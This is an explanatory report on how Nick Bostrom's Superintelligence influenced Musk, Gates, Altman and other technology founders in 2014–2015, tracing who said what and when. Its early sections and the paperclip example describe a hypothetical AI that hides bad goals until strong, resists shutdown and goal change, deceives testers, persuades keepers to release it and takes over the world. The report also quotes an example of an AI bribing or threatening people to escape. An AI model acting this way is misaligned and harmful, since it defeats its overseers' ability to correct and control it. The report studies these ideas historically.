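# How Bostrom's Superintelligence reached Musk, Gates, Altman and other technology founders, 2014–2015

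## The book, its arguments and the people it reached

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control, that human extinction was a plausible result, and that researchers should start work on the problem long before anyone could build such machines. Oxford University Press published the book in the United Kingdom on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September 2014. The New York Times ranked it 17th on its list of best-selling science books for August 2014. Within nine months of its British publication, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman had all recommended it. Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety in January 2015, and that December he and Altman helped to found OpenAI, a laboratory intended to develop AI for the benefit of humanity.

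Those dates suggest, but don't prove, that a book from Oxford changed minds in Silicon Valley. Some of Bostrom's arguments came from writers in California, and a founder might have heard them there first, or have worried about AI for other reasons. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what Bostrom claimed and recommended, and who was already talking to whom in 2014.

Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence since 1998. He founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that closed in April 2024. Its staff studied existential risks, meaning those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. According to *the misfit prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter on the institute's history, superintelligent AI was one of several ideas that FHI's researchers brought to best-seller lists and into serious academic study.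 In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he wanted the book to draw attention to the claim that success in AI might be the most important event in human history, and correspondingly dangerous. He also wanted to make enough progress for readers to see specific research projects they could take up.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people in almost every field that matters. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, quoted this definition in her first notes, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014). Bostrom had explained in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that the chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it excelled only at chess. A company or the whole scientific community does not qualify either, since neither is a single mind. Artificial general intelligence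 (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, is a stage on the way to superintelligence.

**An intelligence explosion is possible.** The British mathematician I. J. Good published the basic thought in 1965, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, quoted it. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom put the speed of it as a ratio:

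rate of gain in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, effort depends on how many good engineers a project can hire. Beyond Bostrom's crossover point, the system does most of the work itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stayed constant and effort grew in proportion to intelligence, intelligence would grow exponentially. If recalcitrance rose steeply, growth would gradually stop. Writers on the subject use "hard takeoff" to mean an intelligence explosion too fast for people to respond to. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was possible, but he considered a fast or moderate one a serious prospect.

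Bostrom did not claim that superintelligence was near. The expert surveys he cited gave combined median estimates of a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and he thought they put too little probability on later dates. But he expected progress from human level to superintelligence to be faster than most of the experts did.

Early critics attacked this step most, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a generally admiring review, collected their objections. Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology makes it progress faster, which weakens the link between effort and gain. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that exponentially growing complexity limits intelligence, so computers might become as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but no cleverer. Nobody could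 settle the matter in 2014 because there was no way to measure recalcitrance near the human level.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A common objection is that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and act on it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) replied that by "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent could have that skill in the highest degree and still lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral facts, if there are any. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. The thesis concerns what is possible, not how easily engineers could give a machine the goal they choose. Bostrom thought a simple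 goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than human welfare.

**Most goals make survival and resources useful.** Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published the underlying idea in 2008. Bostrom listed five such means. An agent that survives can keep working toward its goal, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own life. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing the goal, since a changed agent would work for something else. Better thinking, better technology, and more matter and energy help with nearly every goal. Bostrom attached conditions to these claims, especially the one about matter and energy, since an agent among rivals of similar strength might not find expansion worthwhile. He claimed to predict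 only which means such agents would pursue, not how they would pursue them.

**Good behaviour may stop when the system is strong enough.** Bostrom called this the treacherous turn and illustrated it with a story, in a passage that also appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, self-driving vehicles and military robots have accidents for years, and better software makes the accidents rarer, so people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Then a team tests a general system in isolation, finds it cooperative, and releases it. But a weak system with bad goals also has reason to cooperate, because its makers can still switch it off. The turn could also happen without any plan to deceive. A system with the goal of making its sponsor happy might do so honestly, by being helpful and earning money, until it becomes clever enough to think of implanting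 electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

If the step is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals, and a sceptic can fairly complain that Bostrom left little room for any reassuring evidence.

Bostrom argued that the first project to get far ahead could become a singleton, his term for a single agency that makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world. If the intelligence explosion takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months may finish it before any rival begins, and the resulting system could then stop rivals from ever catching up. The economist Robin Hanson, whose objection Brundage also reported, disagreed. He argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it and no way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world.

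The argument depends on some of its five steps more than others. In the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the conclusion is that existential catastrophe is a *plausible* default outcome of an intelligence explosion, which is itself a serious possibility. A reader can reject the explosion and still accept that intelligence and goals are independent. Even taken together, the five steps do not give a date or a probability.

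### The paperclip example

Bostrom had used a paperclip example to illustrate the danger since at least 2003, and journalists liked it. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), a September 2014 article on the book, opens with it.

Suppose a company gives an AI system one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The system is good at programming and its engineers let it improve its own code, so it soon becomes far more capable than they are. It now understands that people want paperclips only to hold paper together, but understanding what people want doesn't make that its goal. It will make more paperclips if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it controls more steel, energy and computers. People could shut it down or change its goal, and, as Bostrom noted, they are made of matter it could use.

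While the AI is weak, though, open revolt would be a poor plan. Suppose it has a 1% chance of overpowering its makers this month, a 90% chance in two years, and a 95% chance of running unaltered until then. Revolting now gives it a 1% chance of filling the planet with paperclips, while waiting gives it 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. These figures are invented to illustrate Bostrom's reasoning. So for two years the AI runs the factory well and passes every test. By then it is ahead of every other system on Earth, and Bostrom thought a superintelligence could quickly develop weapons able to disarm a nuclear power, among other technologies. It converts the Earth into paperclip factories and then begins converting space.

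Limiting the goal does not obviously help. Bostrom considered an agent told to make just 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could still use extra resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, and then keep checking without end unless something penalized the checking. The machine acts without hatred, following the goal its makers wrote down, which was the wrong one.

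The story depends on each of its steps. If growth were slow, engineers would have years to notice something odd, and if several systems were equally strong, no single one could take over the planet.

### What Bostrom advised

If a machine may hide its aims until it is strong, and the first strong machine may face no rival, then nobody gets a second attempt. Bostrom concluded that before people build a machine cleverer than themselves, they must solve the control problem, which is how to ensure that the machine does what they want.

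Bostrom divided the possible solutions into limiting what a system can do and shaping what it aims at. Limits appealed to many readers. One member of Grace's reading group proposed fixed chips, no network connection and power cells that people would have to replace by hand. Bostrom thought limits would work for a while at best, since a superintelligence on an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it. Shaping a system's aims is also hard, because the obvious instructions go wrong. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong observed that a machine told to keep people safe and happy might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. One proposal in the book is to have the machine pursue whatever we would ask of it if we were as clever as it is. The reviewer in Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* suspected this was cheating, because only the machine could tell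 us whether it had guessed correctly. Brundage agreed with Bostrom that the problem was difficult and added that none of the better solutions was detailed enough for anyone to use soon.

In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) asked for money and talent for research in what he called a tiny field. He thought it most needed mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and perhaps philosophers, and he wanted them in place early so they would be ready when the nature of the challenge became clearer.

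His second piece of advice was the principle of differential technological development, under which society should slow dangerous technologies, above all those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it. For AI, this favours safety work over work that makes systems more capable. Brundage found the principle hard to disagree with but short on detail about which technologies to speed or slow, and how. Readers who feared AI but wanted to build it could also find support in Bostrom's writing. The Karlsruhe map includes an argument from the book that starting early would give society more time to prepare, because society will prepare only once a large effort to build superintelligence is under way, and an early effort starts from weaker technology and takes longer. Bostrom had also written in 2003 that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great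 care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology.

Bostrom was plainer about races. In his model, which Grace summarised for the reading group in *Superintelligence 28*, each team's performance is its capability minus the performance it gives up for safety precautions. If two teams are equally able, the one that takes fewer precautions finishes first, and both know this. Grace pointed out a limit to this effect, since a team that took no precautions would ruin the world by winning. Still, a close race should produce less safety than anyone wants. Bostrom therefore favoured collaboration, ideally beginning before anyone knows who would gain most from working alone. He expected it to slow progress, spread safety ideas and share the benefits more fairly. Brundage doubted the model's assumption that precautions only reduce performance, because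 customers may reward careful firms and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to work well.

Bostrom's last piece of advice is the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and follow widely shared ethical ideals. He made a similar argument in 2003, writing that all humans, at least, should get a significant share of the benefits and warning against building a machine to serve its makers. Brundage replied that calls to build values into technology were not new, and that AI already affected billions of people without being superintelligent.

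The book ends by comparing humanity to a crowd of children holding the triggers of a powerful bomb. *Superintelligence 29*, the reading group's notes on that chapter, paired this image with the opinion of Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who did not think the situation so urgent. Much of the early press was more favorable. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, thought Bostrom had made a strong case that the control problem was the essential task of the age. Brundage complained that other commentators "debunked" the worry by listing what AI could not yet do, though Bostrom had never said the danger was close.

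### The people and institutions in 2014

Elon Musk ran the rocket company SpaceX and the electric car company Tesla. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, was spending most of his time on his charitable foundation. In 2014 Sam Altman became president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in start-ups at their earliest stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer, had argued for more than a decade that the goals of a superintelligent machine would decide humanity's future.

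Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization called the Singularity Institute until 2013. It worked on the mathematics of keeping such machines safe. FHI in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University treated AI as one danger among several. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in the Boston area, was new in 2014 and would soon receive Musk's pledge.

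These groups were connected. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky in 2003, in 2012 and in the book. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, and Bostrom argued in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) that machines might not share human values. When the American edition of the book appeared, MIRI ran the online reading group that Grace led. A technology founder in California could easily have learned much of the book's argument from someone at MIRI without reading it.

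Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* reported in August 2014 that Google had bought the AI company DeepMind earlier that year and created a board to review the safety and ethics of its work. By the spring of 2015, Bostrom had told an interviewer that his ideas had caught on at major technology companies, though he is not the best judge of his own influence.

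### Four questions for the evidence

This report needs to show uptake, meaning that a founder adopted an argument and either credited it, changed his view or acted differently as a result. Four questions distinguish uptake from coincidence.

1. *Had the founder met the idea before?* If he had, the book may have sharpened an old worry, or merely given him something respectable to cite. Dates matter here, and so does knowing whom he had been talking to.

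2. *Did he credit the book?* This is the easiest to check and the easiest to overrate. Recommending a book costs nothing, and people often name a professor for a view they got from a friend.

3. *Did his view or conduct change?* That takes a before and an after. A large gift, a new organisation or the reversal of a stated opinion counts for more than a fresh expression of alarm from someone already alarmed.

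4. *Which of its arguments did he repeat?* The fear that machines will turn on their makers is older than computers and points to nobody in particular. Talk of a "singularity" points away from Bostrom, who dropped the word on the fourth page as a source of confusion and associated it with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. The treacherous turn, the case against racing and the common good principle are better markers. Even they are not conclusive, because Yudkowsky and others had been making related arguments for years.

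## What founders said in public in 2014 and 2015

Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence* in August 2014, Sam Altman in February 2015 and Bill Gates in March 2015. These statements show whom each founder credited and when, but not whether the book changed his mind, because someone who already agreed with it could have recommended it in the same words. The arguments a founder used are better evidence of influence. If he made an argument that was missing from his earlier statements, he probably picked it up in the time between.

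The table lists the main statements in order. "No" means the speaker did not name Bostrom in the remarks journalists and transcribers published.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Named Bostrom? | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2013 | Gates, ABC television | No | AI is a distant and solvable problem |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk, CNBC | No | AI may do things its makers did not expect |
| 2–3 August 2014 | Musk, Twitter | Yes | AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons |
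| Early October 2014 | Musk, Vanity Fair summit | No | Self-improvement plus a harmful goal |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk, MIT | No | Makers overrate their control; governments should oversee AI |
| January 2015 | Musk, Reddit | No | The danger is not near, but safety work should grow now |
| 21 January 2015 | Gates, Backchannel | No | AI that controls resources may have conflicting goals |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates, Reddit | No, but he named Musk | Danger comes a few decades after machines take jobs |
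| February 2015 | Altman, first blog post | Yes | Indifferent machines, useful subgoals, sudden growth |
| March 2015 | Altman, second blog post | No | Governments should regulate; the first system matters most |
| 29 March 2015 | Gates and Musk, Boao Forum | Gates did | Hard takeoff; safety ahead of capability |

### Musk

Musk worried about AI before *Superintelligence* came out. Emerj, a market-research firm that compiled his statements about AI, traced them back to a video of 12 April 2014 in which he and the investor Steve Jurvetson joked about the *Terminator* films. SpaceX had named its data centre after Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the films whose computer network tries to exterminate humanity.

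On 17 June, about two weeks before the British publication date, Musk told CNBC why he had invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up trying to build software with human-level vision, language and motor control. He had also held a stake in DeepMind before Google bought it. He said he wanted to keep an eye on a technology that might turn out badly, not to make a return. He cited *Terminator*, in which the people who built the machines hadn't expected what happened, and said "you have to be careful". When a host asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know.

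Someone posted part of the transcript on LessWrong, the online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, under the title *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. Members disagreed about how much Musk had understood. One objected that the film teaches people to fear an evil machine, and that clever listeners dismiss the whole subject once they realize that this fear is misplaced. Another pointed out that the film's computer attacks when people try to switch it off, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. A third imagined the good that a MIRI report could do if it "magically" reached Musk's desk. That member evidently knew of no contact between MIRI and Musk, which is weak evidence that there was none.

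On the weekend of 2–3 August 2014, Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was "worth reading", that people needed to be "super careful with AI" and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Pasick reprinted both tweets in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. Newcomb (2014) wrote in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that Musk had read the book and that its American release was still a month away. If Musk had read it by then, he had a British or an advance copy.

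Musk clearly credited Bostrom, but he gave no reason why AI would be dangerous, and the boot loader is not one of Bostrom's arguments described in the previous section. At about the same time he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported. The CEO Library's *Our Final Invention* reproduces the tweet in which he called it "also worth reading". Barrat, a documentary film-maker, had argued that a self-improving machine would try to preserve itself and gather resources whatever its purpose. So in August 2014 Musk had at least two books with much the same warning, and he called both "worth reading".

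In June 2014 Musk had cited a film without explaining how AI might become dangerous, but by early October he was describing a mechanism. At Vanity Fair's New Establishment Summit in San Francisco, he told the writer Walter Isaacson that nobody realised how quickly AI was advancing. He feared a machine engaged in "recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function", the quantity it works to maximise, was bad for humanity. He gave the example of a program that must get rid of spam e-mail and decides that the best way is to get rid of people, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014). The two parts of this mechanism match Bostrom's intelligence explosion and orthogonality thesis.

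Musk's spam story is the best clue to where he got the idea, but it doesn't show that he took it directly from the book. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, had told The Next Web about an anti-virus program that filters incoming e-mail, becomes superintelligent and works out that if it kills everyone, nobody will send any more viruses. Pasick quoted the passage in his article about Musk's tweets. Musk could have read it there, heard something like it from an academic, or adapted Bostrom's paperclip example himself. If he got it from Armstrong, the idea traveled from Oxford to a founder in California through a news story.

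Musk's most widely noticed remark came on 24 October, when an audience member at an MIT aerospace symposium asked whether he planned to go into AI. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* printed the exchange. Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he increasingly favoured regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon. The comparison illustrates the control problem, but government regulation is not among Bostrom's main recommendations, and Musk could have picked up the word "existential" elsewhere. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* mentioned that he had joined the Cambridge centre's advisory board several months earlier. Bostrom was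 also on that board, so Musk may have been in touch with academics who held these views before he read the book. Emerj suggested Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* as a source for the demon, because it is mentioned directly under Musk's August tweet.

In 2015 Musk's statements moved closer to Bostrom's practical advice. In a Reddit session that January he said that the danger was "not immediate" but that AI safety needed "a lot more work", according to TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk warned that humanity should be concerned about this* (2015). He pledged his $10 million the same month. On 29 March he compared AI to nuclear research, in which releasing the energy is easy and containing it safely is hard, and concluded that people should put vastly more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI. This is very nearly Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, though Musk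 added that he was not against advancing AI.

By September Musk was correcting his earlier picture of the danger. He told CNN Money that a robot that walked and talked like a person would be obvious, but that people would miss a bank of servers in a dark vault with an intelligence far beyond a human's. In October he appeared on stage with Altman and named AI as one of three fields in which he might start another company, because "maybe not doing something is worse". The same month he told Jurvetson that at college he had picked out AI as one of the technologies that would change humanity. He was recalling this after he had become famous for the subject, but it fits the order of events in 2014. Musk's fear did not come from *Superintelligence*, but the public record is consistent with the book, among other sources, giving him a better account of what there was to fear.

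### Gates

Gates's change of mind is easier to see. In May 2013 a young member of a television audience asked him whether AI would surpass the human mind and what people should do about it. Gates thought it would be a "solvable problem" but a very long way off, and that people had to avoid climate change and other troubles first. Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes* adds that he expected it to take at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil said. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had predicted human-level AI by 2029, so Gates's estimate, taken literally, meant the 2090s or later.

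On 21 January 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked Bill Gates whether AI threatened society or even human survival. Gates distinguished two threats in his answer, which a LessWrong member copied into *Bill Gates: problem of strong AI with conflicting goals*. The first was that machines might replace workers too fast for society to adjust. He did not expect this problem to be dramatic within ten years but thought it could be within twenty or thirty. The second was that "strong AI" might later control resources and have goals that conflicted with those of people. He thought both threats deserved study but that neither was a reason to slow down. When he first took a side, he put himself "more in the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than in Google's. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had warned about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in Wired in 2000, fourteen years before Bostrom's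 book.

A week later, Gates answered questions in the Reddit session that most newspapers quoted. He wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", that he agreed with "Elon Musk and some others", and that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. The term "super intelligence" matches Bostrom's title, but Gates was repeating it from the question. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* also printed that question, in which a user called beastcoin asked how much of an "existential threat" machine superintelligence would be. The Fiscal Times' *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines* (2015) described the concerns Gates shared with Musk as based on Bostrom's work, and cited Musk's August tweet. That overstates Bostrom's influence, since Musk had already voiced those concerns on CNBC in June.

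Gates named Bostrom on 29 March 2015, when Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, questioned him and Musk together at the Boao Forum, a yearly gathering of business and political leaders on the Chinese island of Hainan. Gates said that his own view was no different from Musk's and that he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). FHI published the same words. Both centres had an interest in publicising them, but China Daily (2015) also reported that day that Gates had mentioned the book.

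This time Gates also gave an argument. Evolution, he said, had equipped people with a general-purpose learning algorithm that runs on a very slow computer, with little memory and a poor connection to other computers, the mouth. With the same algorithm on silicon, "you'll be at a superhuman level almost as soon" as it is running. This resembles Bostrom's reason for expecting a short passage from human level to superintelligence, because the machine gains speed, memory and the ability to be copied just by running on silicon. The argument doesn't depend on the machine redesigning itself. Gates added that when people said AI was not a problem, he began to disagree with them: "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" FLI's co-founder Tegmark (2015) reported with evident pleasure in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* that Gates also called FLI's new research programme, which Musk was funding,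 "absolutely fantastic".

So between May 2013 and March 2015 Gates went from describing a distant, solvable problem to describing a huge challenge that others were failing to see. He credited Musk in January and Bostrom in March. The simplest explanation is that Musk's alarm led him to the book, but he could have read it by January and not thought to mention it on Reddit. AI also improved over this period, which might have changed his view by itself. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* reported that he recommended the book again in June 2016, along with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*. *GatesNotes: The Age of AI has begun* lists it among the books that shaped his thinking.

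### Altman's two posts

Altman wrote down his reasons at more length than Musk or Gates. He had planned a single post about what to do, but when he showed drafts to friends he realised that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. He did that in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) and then wrote a sequel on regulation. A LessWrong member later reposted the two together as *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*.

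The first post opens with the claim that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. Bostrom's field draws the same distinction between existential risks and other disasters. Altman argued that a machine could wipe people out without being evil. It might pursue some other goal without caring about them, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using, and a goal such as self-preservation might be easier to achieve without people around. He compared this to the way we wash our hands without bearing any ill will toward the bacteria.

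Altman stated Bostrom's ideas of orthogonality and instrumental convergence in two or three plain sentences. Directly afterward, in parentheses, he called *Superintelligence* an "excellent book" and "the best thing I've seen on this topic". The placement suggests that he was crediting Bostrom for those ideas, and the wording implies that he had seen other things on the topic.

Altman then added his own reasons. Developers usually give a learning program a "fitness function", something to optimise, and he expected that someone would eventually try "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody did, survival would be a useful subgoal for many other functions. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted. He framed the matter as evolution, in which a species that is no longer the fittest may disappear. One of his favourite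 explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, was that biological intelligence might always build machine intelligence, which destroys it and then for some reason hides.

On speed Altman was bolder than his mathematics. He called progress a "double exponential", because human-written programs and computing power improve exponentially and self-improving software will improve itself exponentially as well. But multiply two exponential trends together and the result is a single, faster exponential:

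e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t)

A double exponential requires the growth rate to grow exponentially. In its simplest case, Bostrom's formula gives only exponential growth, and steeper growth needs a further assumption, such as a system that keeps making its own improvement easier. Altman may have had something like that in mind, since he wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", though he allowed in the same sentence that it might be so gradual that people barely noticed.

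Altman was more careful about dates. He argued that nobody understands how human intelligence works, so "we could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away". His undergraduate adviser had become excited about AI again because brain research suggested there might be only one algorithm to find. Gates expressed much the same idea in China a month later, so it was already circulating among technologists and neither man needed to get it from Bostrom. In a footnote to the second post, Altman explained how to estimate the hardware needed. He assumed that a brain has 100 trillion synapses and that each neuron fires five times a second, which gives 500 trillion signals a second, and asked when a machine would have the speed and memory to simulate them. On software, he said only that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, had both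 done better than he expected.

The second post has a plan, which Altman expected readers to find too vague. He wanted the United States and every other government to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, and he thought Washington would need a new agency because it had lost the trust of technology companies. The regulation would do five things:

1. It would let officials observe progress, by looking for groups that seem to be using or training a powerful system and by having companies show regulators their current capabilities from time to time.
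2. It would require safeguards beyond a certain point, such as computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside review of parts of the code.
3. It would require the first such system to do humanity no direct or indirect harm, to detect other such systems in development without acting against them, and otherwise to have no effect on the world.
4. It would fund groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.
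5. It would set up a longer-term way of working out how people and machines could live together, perhaps by merging.

Parts of this could have come from *Superintelligence*. Altman thought what happened with the first system would be very important, and he wanted rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", a blunt version of differential technological development. Like Bostrom, he wanted intensive safety research to start well before anyone needed the results. He also doubted that isolated computers would hold a superhuman system, because "humans will always be the weak link", and cited the AI-in-a-box thought experiments. Those were Yudkowsky's, and he had tested the idea by playing a captive AI and trying to talk a human keeper into letting him out.

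Other parts of Altman's posts differ from Bostrom's argument. They don't mention the treacherous turn. If a weak system may hide its abilities or goals, a company that shows its current capabilities to an inspector may be showing only what the system chose to reveal. Altman's rule for the first system is almost the reverse of a singleton, because the system would watch a rival being built and do nothing. That leaves open who would deal with a second system whose makers ignored the rules. Altman was also less worried about races. He didn't think a little regulation would cost American companies their "huge head start". But on Bostrom's model a secure lead is what lets a team take precautions, so they disagree less on this point than it seems. Neither post includes anything like Bostrom's common good principle.

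Altman ended by thanking seven people for reading drafts. Four were Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, and Geoff Ralston, both colleagues at Y Combinator; Patrick Collison, who had co-founded the payments company Stripe; and Matt Bush. The other three already knew the argument. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI and had written about friendly AI with Bostrom. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was looking at AI risk as a possible cause for donors. Altman singled out the third, Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

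These three had probably been arguing about AI safety together before the book was published. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, identifies its speakers by first name, and they include a Holden, a Luke and a Dario. Holden asked whether MIRI should plan to build its own friendly AI or produce research for everyone, and whether the technical problems it had chosen were useful at all. So when Altman wrote his posts, he could get Bostrom's arguments from Bostrom, from the head of MIRI, or from people who had spent time criticising MIRI. He credited the book, and there is no reason to doubt that he meant it. But he also sent his draft to MIRI's director, so he wasn't relying on Bostrom alone, and we can't tell from the posts what he had believed a year earlier.

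### Other readers, and people who disagreed

Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the concert-listings company Songkick in London, wrote down what he took from the book. *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* covers the intelligence explosion, the chance that one project would become dominant, and the problem of giving a machine good values. Hogarth also picked out points that Musk, Gates and Altman passed over. He noted that a cautious project was unlikely to win an arms race, and that "move fast and break things" is a bad motto for such work. He included Bostrom's question of how to share the wealth from superintelligence with all of humanity. He also included the comparison with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s once cars and tractors could do their work. Similar notes from Musk or Altman would make the book's influence on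 them much easier to judge. Hogarth's notes are undated, though, and he recorded no earlier opinion, so it isn't clear how much the book changed his views.

Some founders met Bostrom in person. Edge, the literary agent John Brockman's website, pictured him at its 2015 "Billionaires' Dinner" with Salar Kamangar, a former chief executive of YouTube and an early member of Google's product team. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), reports that Bostrom was by then travelling nearly every month to give talks, including at Google's headquarters. Private conversations leave less of a record than tweets, so public sources probably understate how many executives had heard his argument, though those who heard it did not necessarily accept it. The Christian Science Monitor noted in August 2014 that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had also invested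 in Vicarious. Musk had said he invested to keep watch on AI, but nothing suggests that Zuckerberg and Bezos had the same purpose.

Gates's phrase "the Google camp" shows that he thought the industry was divided, with Google on the other side. The critics Khatchadourian quoted by name were not founders of large companies. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher said he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, the company Gates had co-founded, thought it was dishonest to call this a debate. He believed that people were turning to metaphysics to cope with being human, and that nobody likes to criticise another person's religion. The man asking the questions at Boao also employed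 a sceptic, Andrew Ng, who was Baidu's chief scientist.

Khatchadourian observed that people who said AI was no problem tended to work in AI. The endorsers mostly did not. They made cars, rockets and software or invested in start-ups. This difference could count against the endorsers, who knew less about what AI systems could do, or equally against the researchers, who had careers to protect. Khatchadourian pointed out that the systems of 2015 could barely guide a robot to open a door. Altman, who did not single out researchers, thought many people were "almost proud" of believing that nobody would ever reproduce in silicon what their own neurons do. He also wrote that "we" have a bad habit of changing the definition of machine intelligence whenever a program becomes good at chess or a quiz show. Neither remark addresses the Mars objection, which is about priorities. Bostrom's answer to that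 objection was that safety research might take longer than the danger took to arrive.

### Newspapers and Wait But Why

Most people who encountered Bostrom's argument in these months did so through an article about Musk. Thousands of users shared or liked his August tweet, and CBS and ABC covered it within two days. According to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), Tech Times and Business Insider told readers that few centres studied such questions and named FHI and CSER. In October, Kedmey (2014) picked up Musk's remark at MIT from the Washington Post for Time in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, and Fortune reprinted the story.

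Press coverage varied a great deal in quality. Pasick gave readers a fair introduction to the book. He quoted Bostrom on why a machine might value nothing except the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky's line that an AI neither loves nor hates you but can use your atoms. He also quoted Daniel Dewey of FHI on an AI that only answers questions and receives a button press for each good answer. Dewey argued that it would want as many presses as possible, might bribe or threaten someone into helping it escape the laboratory, and would then remove anyone who could interfere with the button. Other coverage was much weaker. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* described *Superintelligence* as a book that "involves a robot uprising", and China Daily credited Musk with a garbled version of the remark about learning algorithms that Emerj attributes to Gates. Emerj compiled its list of Musk's statements because so many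 articles repeated one reporter's account of another's story.

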